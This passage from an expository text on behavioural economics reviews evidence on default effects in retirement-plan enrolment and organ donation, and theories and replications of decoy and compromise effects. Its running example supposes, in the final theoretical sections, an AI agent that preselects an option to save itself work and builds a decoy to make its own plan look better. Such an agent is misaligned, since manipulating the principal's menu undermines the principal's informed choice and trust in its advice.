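Madrian and Shea (2000) found such a case at a large American health-care and insurance company. Their study, *The Power of Suggestion*, was published in a journal in 2001 and became the best-known evidence on defaults. The company offered a 401(k) plan, an American retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary and to which employers often add money. Employees could contribute up to 15% of their pay. Once they had worked there for a year, the company added 50 cents for every dollar they contributed, on contributions of up to 6% of pay.

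Before 1 April 1998, employees had to wait a year and then sign up for the retirement plan, choosing a contribution rate and dividing the money among nine funds. From that date, the company automatically enrolled all new employees unless they opted out. It set their contribution at 3% of pay and put all of it into a money market fund, which holds safe, short-term debt and usually earns less than stocks over long periods. Employees could change the rate or the funds at any time. Existing employees still had to sign up.

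In June 1999, 86% of the employees hired in the first year of automatic enrolment were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired the year before. This comparison understates the initial effect, because the earlier group had had an extra year to sign up. In June 1998, when that group had the same 3 to 15 months of service, only 37% had joined. At equal lengths of service, automatic enrolment raised participation by 49 percentage points.

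The company had also ended the one-year wait in April 1998, which could have raised participation on its own. To check, Madrian and Shea compared two groups of employees who had to sign up for themselves. One group had waited the full year, while the other could join as soon as the rule changed. After 15 to 27 months of service, 48.7% of the first group and 49.4% of the second were in the plan, so earlier access seems to have made almost no difference.

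The increase was largest among groups that had rarely joined before. Among employees with the same length of service, participation rose from 22% to 81% for Black employees and from 43% to 88% for white employees. Participation across pay groups ranged from 13% to 68% before automatic enrolment and from 80% to 95% under it. About 15% of the new employees opted out in their first month, and hardly any left the plan afterwards. If many had wanted to leave but kept putting it off, participation should have fallen over time.

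### What the default did to people who would have saved anyway

Automatic enrolment brought in people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it also changed how much other people saved, which complicates the case for it.

| After 3 to 15 months of service | Had to sign up | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Contributing exactly 3% of pay, as a share of all employees | 4% | 65% |
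| Average contribution of those in the plan | 7.4% | 4.4% |

Some of the clustering at 3% is unavoidable, because people who would not have joined on their own have to contribute at some rate. Madrian and Shea worked out how much of it this could explain. Automatic enrolment brought an extra 48.5% of employees into the plan. Suppose that every one of them stayed at 3%. Another 4.4% would have chosen 3% anyway, so we should find

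48.5% + 4.4% = 52.9%

of employees at that rate. The actual figure was 65.1%, which leaves 12.2% of employees who would probably have joined without the default and chosen a different rate. That is about a third of the 37% who would have joined anyway. The true number may be higher, because some of the extra participants probably chose a rate other than 3%, and others must then have taken their places in the 65.1%.

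Most of these people would have saved more than 3%. Among employees who had signed up for themselves, the most common rate was 6%, above which the company added no more money. The new employees had to wait a year for that money, but this explains little of the difference. When most of the earlier group were also still waiting for it, 30% of those in the plan contributed 6% and only 11% contributed 3%.

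The default fund had a similar effect. Automatically enrolled employees put 80% of their contributions into the money market fund and 16% into stocks. Other employees put less than 10% into the money market fund and about 70% into stocks. Of the new employees, 61% had the company's exact default, a 3% contribution invested entirely in the money market fund. Only 1% of employees hired earlier had chosen that combination.

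Even people who changed part of the arrangement often kept the rest. Of the automatically enrolled savers who had changed something, 30% still had all their money in the money market fund, compared with about 6% of savers in the two groups hired just before them. The default also seems to have influenced employees it did not apply to. Those hired under the old rule who signed up after April 1998 chose the money market fund much more often than those who had signed up before. Madrian and Shea thought these employees had taken the default as the company's advice, which is one of several possible reasons defaults work.

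The default led some people to save more and others to save less. Multiplying participation by the average contribution gives average saving of about 2.7% of pay per employee under the old rule (0.37 × 7.4%) and 3.8% under the new one (0.86 × 4.4%). So average saving rose by about 1% of pay in the first year or so, much less than the jump in participation might suggest.

The increase might not last, either, because employees who sign up for themselves contribute more, and more of them sign up as time passes. Madrian and Shea simulated 20 years of saving under both rules, with investment returns drawn from 1926 to 1997. The average balance was typically higher under the old rule from the fourth year onwards, and by the twentieth year the median employee had more than twice as much under it. Employees at the 25th percentile did better with automatic enrolment until the nineteenth year, since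 many of them would otherwise have joined late.

This was a worst case, because the simulation assumed that nobody ever changed their contribution rate or funds. In fact, the share of automatically enrolled savers who kept the whole default fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. The journal version omits the simulation and mentions only its result, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011). The simulation is best read as a warning about a default that combines a low contribution with a low-return fund. An employer could avoid much of the problem by choosing a different default.

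### How the gap changes over three years

Other employers introduced automatic enrolment around the same time, so researchers could check whether the first company was unusual. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, review 25 years of this work, much of it their own. At several large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months of service and by 31 to 34 points after 36 months.

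The gap narrows mainly because people who have to sign up for themselves gradually do so. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, participation among these employees rose from 37% to 49% in a year, while participation under automatic enrolment stayed near 85%. Part of the early effect therefore comes from immediately enrolling people who would have joined a year or two later. But even after three years, about a third of employees were in the plan only because of automatic enrolment.

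Patterson and Skimmyhorn (2020), in *How do Behavioral Approaches to Increase Savings Compare?*, found that automatic enrolment raised participation by 37 percentage points in the US Army, whose recruits are younger and less well paid than most American workers. Emails encouraging soldiers to save raised it by less than 1 point. They also summarise a 2004 study by James Choi and colleagues, in which automatic enrolment raised participation by 45 to 56 points after a year. Its effect on the average contribution rate, measured over periods of up to 35 months, ranged from a fall of 0.19 points to a rise of 0.55 points. A company could therefore double the number of savers and hardly change how much its staff saved on average.

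One employer in the review by Beshears and colleagues raised its default contribution from 3% to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the employer's full matching contribution. The contribution rates below are for employees with 15 to 24 months of service.

| Default rate | Employees contributing 3% | Employees contributing 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 24% |
| 6% | 4% | 49% |

Madrian and Shea had reported that plan administrators worried a higher rate would make more people opt out, but at this company participation was about the same under both defaults. The lower default had left many employees without money that their employer would have given them.

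### Automatic enrolment without a match

The early studies all looked at companies that also matched employees' contributions. Much of the high participation might have been due to the match, since an employee who opted out would be turning down part of their pay. *The Impact of Employer Matching on Savings Plan Participation Under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2007) estimated that if a company stopped adding 50 cents per dollar on the first 6% of pay, participation six months after employees became eligible would fall by 5 to 11 percentage points.

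Automatic enrolment would therefore still have a large effect without a match. The first company's results support this, because its new employees reached 86% participation before most of them were entitled to any matching money, although they could expect it after a year. Removing the tax advantages as well, or offering a plan that was plainly bad for employees, would be a much harder test. Many of the people in these studies would probably accept the default on reflection, and the effect could be smaller if they had a strong reason to reject it.

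### Agreeing now to save more later

A low default contribution leaves some people saving less than they want, and a high one may be more than a new employee can afford. Madrian and Shea suggested starting with a low rate and raising it automatically in small steps. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Thaler and Benartzi tested a version in which employees agreed in advance to future increases.

Save More Tomorrow was designed for people who intend to save more but don't. In a survey that Beshears and colleagues describe, 68% of employees at a large company thought they saved too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did. Employees did not have to cut their spending when they joined the plan. Their contribution rate went up with each pay rise, so their take-home pay did not fall. The increases continued automatically until the rate reached a set limit or the employee asked to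 stop.

The first company to try it was a mid-sized manufacturer, where a financial adviser met employees and usually recommended that they raise their contributions by 5% of pay straight away. Those who said they couldn't afford this could join the new plan instead, and 78% of them did. Their average contribution went from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay over 40 months and four pay rises, and four-fifths stayed in the plan through the fourth pay rise. Employees who had taken the adviser's first recommendation went from about 4% to about 9% and stayed there.

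Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to the two groups at random, so this is not a reliable comparison of the two approaches. People who joined the plan had also met an adviser and agreed to save more. Auto-escalation, by contrast, is a default under which contributions rise each year unless the saver opts out, and fewer people accept increases made this way. In a later study of nine firms, summarised in NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), only 40% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. This is one reason recent estimates of long-run savings are much smaller than the early results.

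### Organ donation: consent and transplants

The most famous example of a default comes from organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, compared European countries where people must register to become donors with countries where the law presumes consent unless people object. In Germany, which required registration, 12% of people had consented, against 99.98% in neighbouring Austria, which presumed consent.

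They also asked 161 people in an online experiment whether they would be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors. When the default was to donate, 82% did, and when there was no default and people had to choose, 79% did. In this experiment, at least, presuming consent came closer than requiring registration to the result without a default.

The figures for Germany and Austria measure legal consent. An Austrian who has never thought about organ donation counts as consenting, so nearly universal consent does not mean that nearly everyone decided to donate. A donation also requires a death in circumstances that allow a transplant, and hospital staff who identify the donor in time. In many countries with presumed consent, doctors still ask the family, who may refuse. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised actual donation by about 16%, far less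 than the difference in consent rates.

Later studies differ on whether presumed-consent laws raise donation. Abadie and Gay (2006), in *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation*, compared 22 countries and estimated that donation was 25% to 30% higher under presumed consent, after allowing for other differences between the countries. Arshad, Anderson and Sharif (2019), in *Comparison of Organ Donation and Transplantation Rates Between Opt-Out and Opt-In Systems*, compared 35 countries and found no significant difference between the two systems in donation from people who had died.

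Countries that presume consent may also have better transplant services or different attitudes to donation, so differences in donation rates between countries may not be due to the law. Dallacker and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-Out Defaults Do Not Increase Organ Donation Rates*, instead followed five places that had switched to presumed consent (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales). They found no increase in donation from deceased donors after the switch. This is probably better evidence of what a country can expect from changing the default alone, although five cases are few. In a retirement plan, by contrast, the payroll department carries out the default, and money goes into the account without anyone else having to agree.

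### From company practice to law

Few American companies used automatic enrolment when Madrian and Shea wrote, but the evidence on participation helped to change that. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 encouraged employers to adopt automatic enrolment and automatic increases in contributions, and to add contributions of their own. Employers no longer had to pass yearly tests of whether their plan favoured highly paid staff if they followed certain rules. These required the default contribution to start at 3% of pay or more and reach at least 6% within a few years.

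The law still left the decision to employers. By 2019, according to Beshears and colleagues, 40% of private-sector workers who participated in a 401(k) or similar plan were in one with automatic enrolment. At the end of 2023, 59% of the plans run by the investment company Vanguard used it. Italy, Lithuania, New Zealand, Poland, Turkey and the United Kingdom have made automatic enrolment compulsory in workplace pensions.

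In the United States, the SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 requires automatic enrolment in most new 401(k) plans, with exemptions for very small and new businesses. Employers must set the starting contribution at 3% to 10% of pay, then raise it by 1 percentage point a year to at least 10% but no more than 15%. The requirement took effect in 2025, and employees can still opt out or choose a different rate. According to NBER, ten states also require employers without a 401(k) plan to enrol their workers automatically in individual retirement accounts.

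The law requires the increases that Madrian and Shea suggested, but an employer can still choose the 3% starting rate at which many employees clustered in 1999. Someone who starts at 3% and accepts every increase will reach 10% after seven years with the same employer.

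## 1989 to 2016: rival explanations of the three effects

An employer who wants to set a good default retirement contribution needs to know why people keep it. A letter recommending 6% might persuade employees who stay at 3% because they trust the employer's judgement, but it will probably do little for those who keep putting off the form. Several different processes could also explain why adding a decoy or a middle option changes choice shares. The explanations matter because they have different implications for when the effects will appear and whether they harm the chooser.

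### Looking for a reason

In 1989, Simonson proposed that people who can't settle a tradeoff look for a reason they could defend, such as that B beats the 7-day plan or avoids both extremes. His classroom experiments supported the prediction that expecting to justify a choice strengthens the decoy effect, but their results for middle options were mixed. People may also want reasons that satisfy only themselves, so an effect in private choices doesn't refute the explanation.

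Menu effects in animals are harder to explain by a search for reasons. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) cites studies that found these effects in birds, bees and amoeba-like organisms. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds cats, frogs and monkeys. Bees don't prepare to defend their choices, so the search for reasons can't explain every decoy effect. It could still explain much of what students do, since similar behaviour in bees and students may have different causes.

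### What a menu suggests about other people

In 1995 the economist Birger Wernerfelt explained the compromise effect as a sensible inference from the menu. Similarly, a traveller who knows they are of average height but doesn't know the local clothing sizes can sensibly buy a medium, assuming that the shop stocks sizes to fit its customers. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes Wernerfelt's consumers as unsure how much they value a particular level of an attribute, but as having a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They use the menu to work out what other people want and what the market offers.

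Suppose the principal's firm minds downtime about as much as a typical firm. If the agent offers only A and B, the principal can't tell which one suits a typical firm. If the agent adds C, and the principal assumes that the three plans cover the range of what firms need, B is a reasonable guess. The longer menu has given the principal information about which plan fits their tastes, without changing those tastes.

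The economist Emir Kamenica extended this idea in 2008 by including the seller's incentives. In his model, the seller knows what buyers generally need, but some buyers don't know which product would suit them, so they learn from the product line. This can produce a compromise effect even though everyone is reasoning correctly. But a seller may gain by stocking an expensive product that hardly anyone will buy, because it makes the next most expensive one look more suitable. The $429 bread maker at Williams-Sonoma could have worked this way.

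In a 1997 experiment, Drazen Prelec, Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer tried to measure how much of the effect this reasoning explains. They asked participants where they thought each product lay in the whole market, from cheap and basic to expensive and good, and used the answers to calculate the shift that inference alone should produce. The calculated shift accounted for about two-thirds of the average effect and half of the variation between product categories. But participants might have adjusted their beliefs about the market to fit a preference they already had, so the result doesn't prove that the beliefs came first.

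Other results suggest that inference can't be the whole explanation. In Simonson and Tversky's camera experiment, people who had already seen five cameras showed the same compromise effect as people who had not. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, point out that the effect also appears when people see all three options before they choose between pairs. If people had learned from the three options where typical needs lie, they should still know it when they choose between pairs, so pairs and triples should give similar results.

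### Value that comes from comparison

Another possibility is that people judge an option partly by how well it compares with the others, even when those comparisons tell them nothing useful. Tversky and Simonson set this out formally in 1993 in *Context-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, an option's value is the sum of two parts. One is the ordinary weighted sum of its attributes, with weights that can depend on menus the person has seen before. The other is a bonus for how well it compares with each other option now on the menu:

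V(x; S) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + θ × [sum of R(x, y) over every other option y in S].

Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's scores for option x on the two attributes, b₁ and b₂ are the weights, and θ sets how much the comparisons count. R(x, y) is the relative advantage of x over y:

R(x, y) = advantages of x / (advantages of x + penalties for its disadvantages).

The penalty for a disadvantage is at least as large as the disadvantage itself, because of loss aversion, and it grows faster than in proportion. To see what this does, let the penalty be the square of the disadvantage and set b₁, b₂ and θ to 1. Suppose the principal scores the plans as follows:

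| Plan | Speed | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 7-day plan | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 14 | 16 |

A is 4 points faster than B and 4 points less safe, so R(A, B) = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. R(B, A) is also 0.2, and the two plans tie at 16.2.

Adding the 7-day plan raises both values. B is better than the 7-day plan by 1 point on each attribute and has no disadvantages, so R = 2/(2 + 0) = 1. A is 5 points faster than the 7-day plan but 3 points less safe, so R = 5/(5 + 9) = 0.36. B's value is now 16 + 0.2 + 1 = 17.2 and A's is 16 + 0.2 + 0.36 = 16.56, so the decoy has broken the tie in favour of B.

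When the menu has plan C instead, B has a disadvantage of 4 points against each neighbour, while A has a disadvantage of 8 points against C. The relative advantage of A over C is 8/(8 + 64) = 0.11, and that of B over C is 0.2. B therefore gets 16.4, while A and C each get 16.31, so the middle plan wins. This result depends on the penalty growing faster than the disadvantage. If the penalty were simply twice the disadvantage, the relative advantage would be 1/3 in every comparison and the three plans would tie.

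The formula also helps explain why an extreme range decoy worked no better than a moderate one in the 1982 experiment by Huber and colleagues. When one option dominates another, R is 1 however large the gap is. A decoy that is as safe as B but slower therefore gives B a bonus of 1, whether the decoy scores 5 or 3 for speed. A's bonus rises from 0.24 with the first decoy to 0.30 with the second, because A has a larger speed advantage over the slower decoy. The model thus predicts a slightly smaller effect from the more extreme decoy, which is close to the 1982 result.

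But the model fails to predict the similarity effect. Suppose the agent adds a plan that resembles A, with 11 for speed and 5 for safety. A gets a bonus of 0.5 from the comparison and B gets 0.17, so A moves ahead of B. In experiments on the similarity effect, A usually loses more than B when a similar option is added. Roe and colleagues proved that the 1993 model can't produce the similarity effect, whatever numbers are used.

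### Preferences that build up over time

Roe and colleagues proposed one theory to explain the similarity, decoy and compromise effects. In this theory, a preference develops over a series of moments. At each moment, the person attends to one attribute and compares each option with the average of the others on that attribute. Preference for an option rises if it compares well and falls if it compares badly. Attention then shifts at random, and the person chooses when one preference becomes strong enough or time runs out.

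This process alone explains the similarity effect. A and another fast plan both gain when attention is on speed and lose when it is on safety. They therefore tend to be ahead at the same moments and split the choices made then, while B gets all the choices made when attention is on safety.

To explain the other two effects, the theory adds inhibition between options, which is stronger the closer they are on the map. With the 7-day plan on the menu, written D, B's preference changes like this from one moment to the next:

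new P(B) = 0.94 × P(B) − 0.025 × P(D) − 0.001 × P(A) + B's latest comparison.

Roe and colleagues used these three coefficients to simulate the similarity effect. The 0.94 means that people slowly forget earlier comparisons. The other two set how strongly close options inhibit each other and how strongly distant ones do.

Since D is worse than B on both attributes, the preference for D tends to become negative. If it reaches −4, B gains −0.025 × −4 = 0.1 at each step, while A, which is farther from D, gains only 0.004. These gains accumulate, so D strengthens the preference for B. Inhibition explains the compromise effect less directly. The middle option competes with both extremes, so it tends to be ahead when they are both behind. The extremes tend to be ahead at the same moments, so they split the choices made then, as two similar options do.

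Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote proposed a different version in 2014, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, in which options race towards a threshold without inhibiting each other. According to Hasan and colleagues, each option's speed depends on a weighted sum of its comparisons with the others, and comparisons between similar attribute values get more weight. The comparison between target and decoy favours the target and gets a lot of weight, so the target is more likely to win. Eye-tracking research gives some support to theories of this kind. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) summarises it as showing that people typically compare options in pairs, one attribute at a time.

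If preferences take time to build up, hurrying people should weaken the effects. In an experiment that Howes and colleagues describe, Jonathan Pettibone gave participants 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at three options. Both the decoy effect and the compromise effect were smaller when participants had less time. This counts against the idea that the effects come from a quick, careless glance at the menu. It doesn't favour one theory of deliberation over another, because finding a reason or comparing options also takes time.

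A more specific test controls which options people compare. Evans, Holmes and colleagues, in *The Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction and Repulsion Effects in Decision-making*, asked 50 students to pick the largest of three rectangles. The target and competitor had equal areas, one taller and the other wider, and the decoy was slightly smaller than the target. The students saw the rectangles one at a time, for a second each. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people saw all three side by side. The table gives the target's share of choices, excluding choices of the decoy, so 50% means no decoy effect.

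| Order | One at a time | Side by side, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor, decoy, target | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Competitor, target, decoy | 58.7% | 58.6% |
| Decoy, target, competitor | 56.0% | 65.7% |
| Decoy, competitor, target | 47.5% | 36.5% |
| Target, competitor, decoy | 40.8% | 43.3% |
| Target, decoy, competitor | 40.3% | 62.1% |

When the rectangles were side by side, the target did better than the competitor in all four orders that put it next to the decoy, and worse in both orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy. We should expect this if people mostly compare neighbours.

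When the rectangles appeared one at a time, the target did well if the competitor came first and badly if the target came first. Some orders may have made it harder to see that the decoy was inferior to the target. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a decoy that was equally inferior to the target and the competitor. The pattern was almost the same, which meant that much of it did not depend on dominance. The researchers attributed the pattern to forgetting, which weakens comparisons involving the earlier rectangles. The 2014 model needed an extension to fit these results because the original version made no predictions about order.

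### How a decoy can be evidence

The theories above describe how people might arrive at a choice. Howes and colleagues instead asked what a person should choose if they can't work out exactly what each option is worth, and argued that such a person can choose better by taking the decoy into account.

Their simplest argument needs only three options of unknown value. Suppose the values of A, B and D are independent draws from the same distribution, and that ties don't occur. With no other information, B is better than A with probability 1/2. There are six equally likely ways to rank the three options:

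| Ranking, best first | Is B better than D? | Is B better than A? |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, D | yes | yes |
| B, D, A | yes | yes |
| A, B, D | yes | no |
| A, D, B | no | no |
| D, A, B | no | no |
| D, B, A | no | yes |

If we learn that B is better than D, only the first three rankings remain possible. B is better than A in two of them, so the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It rises because B has won a comparison and A hasn't. For the same reason, a tennis player who has just beaten someone is a better bet than one we know nothing about.

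A real chooser also knows something about A. Howes and colleagues therefore simulated a chooser that makes two kinds of observation about gambles. It estimates, with some random error, each gamble's expected value (the probability of winning multiplied by the prize). It also compares the gambles to see which probabilities and which prizes are larger. It combines both observations with its experience of what gambles are usually like, and picks the gamble with the highest expected value given all this information.

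This chooser earned more on average than one that used only the error-prone estimates. It also showed decoy, compromise and similarity effects. When the estimates had no error, the decoy effect disappeared, because a person who knows exactly what A and B are worth learns nothing from D. The theory therefore predicts smaller effects when people can calculate accurately.

The researchers then compared the simulation with an experiment that Douglas Wedell published in 1991. One of Wedell's problems offered an 83% chance of $12 or a 67% chance of $15. These are worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average, so it is hard to tell by estimating which is worth more. One decoy, a 78% chance of $10, was worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff. Another, a 62% chance of $13, was worse than the second in both. In about 20% of the matched pairs of problems, people switched gambles when the decoy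 changed, each time choosing the gamble that was better than the decoy in both respects. A decoy that was worse than both gambles had no effect. After the researchers adjusted three parameters, the simulation matched Wedell's results to within about 1.2 percentage points on average.

The theory does less well with phantom decoys, which are better than the target but unavailable. According to the theory, they should hurt the target because it loses a comparison with them. They did so in an experiment with gambles, but mostly helped the target in experiments with consumer products. In one group of 262 people choosing products, 79 shifted reliably towards the target and only 27 shifted reliably away from it, the direction the theory predicts.

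The 2/3 argument is also hard to apply to the original experiments, because it treats D as an independent draw, while researchers usually make a decoy by worsening the target. If our AI agent writes plan B and then creates the 7-day plan by adding a day and subtracting 2 points of safety, B will beat the decoy whether B is good or bad. Beating the decoy is then no evidence that B is better than A, and the probability that B is better stays at 1/2. A person who doesn't know how the decoy was made may still be reasoning well from what they know, but their choice will be no better than chance.

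### What should happen with a random menu

The explanations make different predictions about a randomly drawn menu. Suppose the agent tells the principal that a computer picked three plans at random from a thousand workable ones, without regard to what any firm needs. Plan B may still be in the middle, but its position is no longer evidence of what suits a typical firm. If the compromise effect comes from assuming that menus reflect people's needs, it should shrink or disappear once people know the menu is random.

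If people are looking for a defensible reason, "B is the middle one" is as good a reason as before. The 1993 formula gives the same values, and inhibition between options works the same way, so these accounts predict little change.

If a decoy is evidence, we should expect almost the opposite. When the options are drawn at random, beating D does make B more likely to be better than A. The decoy effect should therefore survive a random menu, but disappear when people learn that someone made the decoy by worsening the target. An experiment that varied both conditions could separate the explanations quite well.

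The existing evidence is less direct. In the rectangle experiment, a computer varied the dimensions at random on each trial, so students couldn't infer from the rectangles what other people wanted. Their choices still shifted by up to 12 percentage points in either direction, which supports explanations based on comparison, at least for judgements of size. The animal studies also suggest that menu effects don't require beliefs about why someone offered the options. But none of these experiments compared people who knew the menu was random with people who believed someone had designed it for them. The 1997 estimate of two-thirds is the best evidence here that inference matters for consumer products.

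### Why people keep a default

Defaults need their own explanations because they don't change the set of options. The simplest is that switching takes effort. An employee who wants to leave the default has to find the form, compare the funds and decide. If the employee would pay $30 to avoid this work and would gain only $20 by switching, keeping the default is sensible.

Procrastination can produce the same behaviour even when changing is clearly worthwhile. Suppose the form takes $30 worth of effort and each day of delay costs $1 in lost savings. Filling it in today costs $30 and filling it in tomorrow costs $31, so someone who weighs the two days equally does it today. Someone who counts tomorrow's costs at 90% of today's compares $30 with 0.9 × $31 = $27.90, and waits. The comparison is the same the next day, so an employee who always expects to fill in the form tomorrow can lose $365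 in a year by putting off a $30 task.

If effort or procrastination fully explained the default effect, it would disappear when everyone has to answer and every answer takes the same effort. Yet Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students, who all had to mark an answer, favoured the option that was already in place and came first on the list. Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment also found a large effect when changing the answer took almost no work. Effort may matter a great deal in a retirement plan, but something else must also contribute to the effect.

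One possible explanation for the default effect is that people read the default as advice, as Madrian and Shea had suspected. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested this idea in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), with four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants imagined setting a policy and chose its default. Others learned which default a policymaker had chosen and judged what the policymaker thought people should do.

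Participants who favoured organ donation were more likely to make donation the default. Participants asked about a policymaker who had made donation the default tended to infer that the policymaker favoured it. So the default carried information about the views of the person who set it. The researchers concluded that default effects occur partly because people draw this inference. Their experiments are stronger evidence that people draw such inferences than they are of how much of a real default effect the inferences explain.

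If people treat a default as advice, it should influence them less when they distrust the person who set it or know that person has no relevant knowledge. A default chosen by a coin toss should have no influence. The procrastination explanation predicts no difference, because the form takes the same effort no matter who chose the default or why.

Another explanation is that the default becomes the reference point from which people consider the alternatives. Isaac Dinner, Eric Johnson and colleagues tested this in three experiments in 2011. In one scenario, a contractor had fitted a renovated house with either incandescent bulbs or energy-saving fluorescent ones, and would swap them for free. About 44% of participants chose incandescent bulbs when these were already installed, compared with about 20% when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

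The researchers also asked people to list their thoughts as they decided. People tended to think first of reasons to keep the default, and they listed more of them. The first reasons to come to mind may make it harder to think of reasons for the alternative. When the researchers had people think about the alternative first, the default effect weakened. This is good evidence that the reasons weren't just justifications people made up after deciding. A later meta-analysis compared effort, implied advice and reference points across many experiments.

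Roe and colleagues' theory allows for something similar by letting an option start with some preference before the comparisons begin. But with 94% of each preference carried forward at every step, less than 5% of this head start would remain after 50 steps. A default that worked only this way would matter less the longer people thought, whereas decoy and compromise effects tend to increase with time.

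### When following the menu is a mistake

Whether following the menu is a mistake depends on why the person does it. A principal can reasonably treat a default or a middle option as information if the agent knows the subject and wants what the principal wants. If the agent preselects B to save itself work, a principal who makes the same inference reaches the wrong conclusion, even though they may have reasoned just as well.

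The comparison bonus in the 1993 model is harder to defend. Once the agent has started on B, the 7-day plan doesn't affect how long the migration takes or how likely it is to fail. A principal who preferred A but switched because B beat the 7-day plan has got a worse result by their own standards. So has someone who goes against their own view of what matters to choose the option that is easiest to justify, as the student in Simonson's supermarket example seems to have done. If the principal is undecided between A and B, letting the 7-day plan break the tie does little harm.

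Howes and colleagues argue that a comparison process need not be a defect, because people who can't calculate values exactly need some way to use simple comparisons, and the mechanisms in the other theories may be efficient ways to do it. Such a mechanism could work well on the menus people usually meet and still fail on a menu that someone has designed to exploit it. Hao and Lewis (2024) add that people rank attribute values differently, which partly explains why only some people's choices reverse.

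Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, studied a planner who can see that people keep a default but doesn't know whether this reflects a real preference or a mistake. If people keep it because opting out is a real burden, the planner should choose the default that the fewest people will want to leave. If they keep it by mistake, the planner may do better to push them into making an active choice, for example by setting a default that few people would want to keep. Employees who know what they want will benefit from having to choose, but those who don't understand the funds may choose something worse than a well-designed default.

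## 2008 to 2026: where decoy and compromise effects hold and where they fail

The opening chapter of behavioural economist Dan Ariely's 2008 bestseller *Predictably Irrational* centres on the decoy effect. His main example was a magazine that offered a web subscription, a print subscription for $125, and both together, also for $125. The print subscription is a decoy, since the combined one adds web access at no extra cost. In Ariely's class of business students, 32% chose the combined subscription without the decoy and 84% chose it with the decoy. Other researchers had reported a rise from 43% to 72% with 59 students.

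Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tried to repeat this result with much larger samples. The combined subscription's share was 26% without the decoy and 23% with it among 256 picnickers in Boston, and 25% and 21% in a web survey of 2,003 people. The web survey is harder to interpret because 18% of people offered the decoy chose it. Some of them may have clicked at random to finish the survey, and others may have wanted a print magazine.

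### Thirty-eight studies

The failed replications were part of a set of 38 studies. Frederick and colleagues had noticed that nearly all earlier demonstrations of the effect described every attribute with a number. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with other kinds of options, including Simonson and Tversky's pens and paper towels, and could not reproduce any of the five.

In 19 of their own studies, at least one attribute was something people could see, taste or recognise. Participants drank Kool-Aid, ate jelly beans, looked at photographs of hotel rooms, or chose between films they had heard of. The decoys included a mouldy orange and a grape drink at half strength. None of the 19 decoys significantly raised the target's share. The weak grape drink seemed to put people off grape, whose share fell from 53% to 39%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.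 The researchers called it a repulsion effect when a decoy made the target less popular. The clearest case was a bottled water whose share fell from 70% to 52% when the menu also included a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water.

A fall in the target's share of all choices can be misleading, because anyone who takes the decoy can't take the target. One hotel room's share fell from 70% to 67%, but 13% of people chose the decoy. Among the rest, the room's share was 67/87, or 77%, a gain of 7 points. Castillo similarly notes that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects, only one of which violates regularity. But the 19 studies show no consistent gain even when we leave out the people who chose a decoy. The target gained at least 5 points in four studies and lost at least 5 points in five, which is roughly what we would expect by chance if decoys had no effect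 on average.

These studies differed from the earlier ones in more than the use of numbers, so the researchers also ran experiments that kept the options the same and changed only how they were described. They gave a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating out of 10 or a photograph of the screen. The table gives the target's share of all choices.

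| Target | Description | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Percentage | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516 | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Percentage | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33 | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television | Rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

All three effects with numbers are statistically significant, unlike the changes with wheels or photographs. The drop for the television comes close to significance. The television's decoy cost $11 less than the target, so it was not strictly a decoy, but its rating was so much lower that hardly anyone wanted it.

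In a repeat of the television experiment with 4,033 web users, the result with numerical ratings depended on the analysis. The target's share of all choices was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it. But 161 people chose the decoy, and the researchers assumed they had answered at random. If so, about 161 people had also picked each of the other televisions at random. Subtracting them, and a matching number from the two-television menu, gives the target a share of 10% without the decoy and 23% with it. With photographs, the same adjustment gives 8% without the decoy and 7% with it. The effect with numerical ratings is therefore less certain here than in the smaller studies.

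Having the numbers in mind did not always make the decoy work. In another experiment, people estimated the chances shown on the wheels before choosing. Their estimates were accurate, averaging 71% for a true chance of 73%, but the decoy still didn't increase the target's share. When people rated the television pictures before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%.

Frederick and colleagues found a significant decoy effect in four of the five cases that used only numbers and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. They found none in the 27 cases in which people could experience an attribute or judge it without a number.

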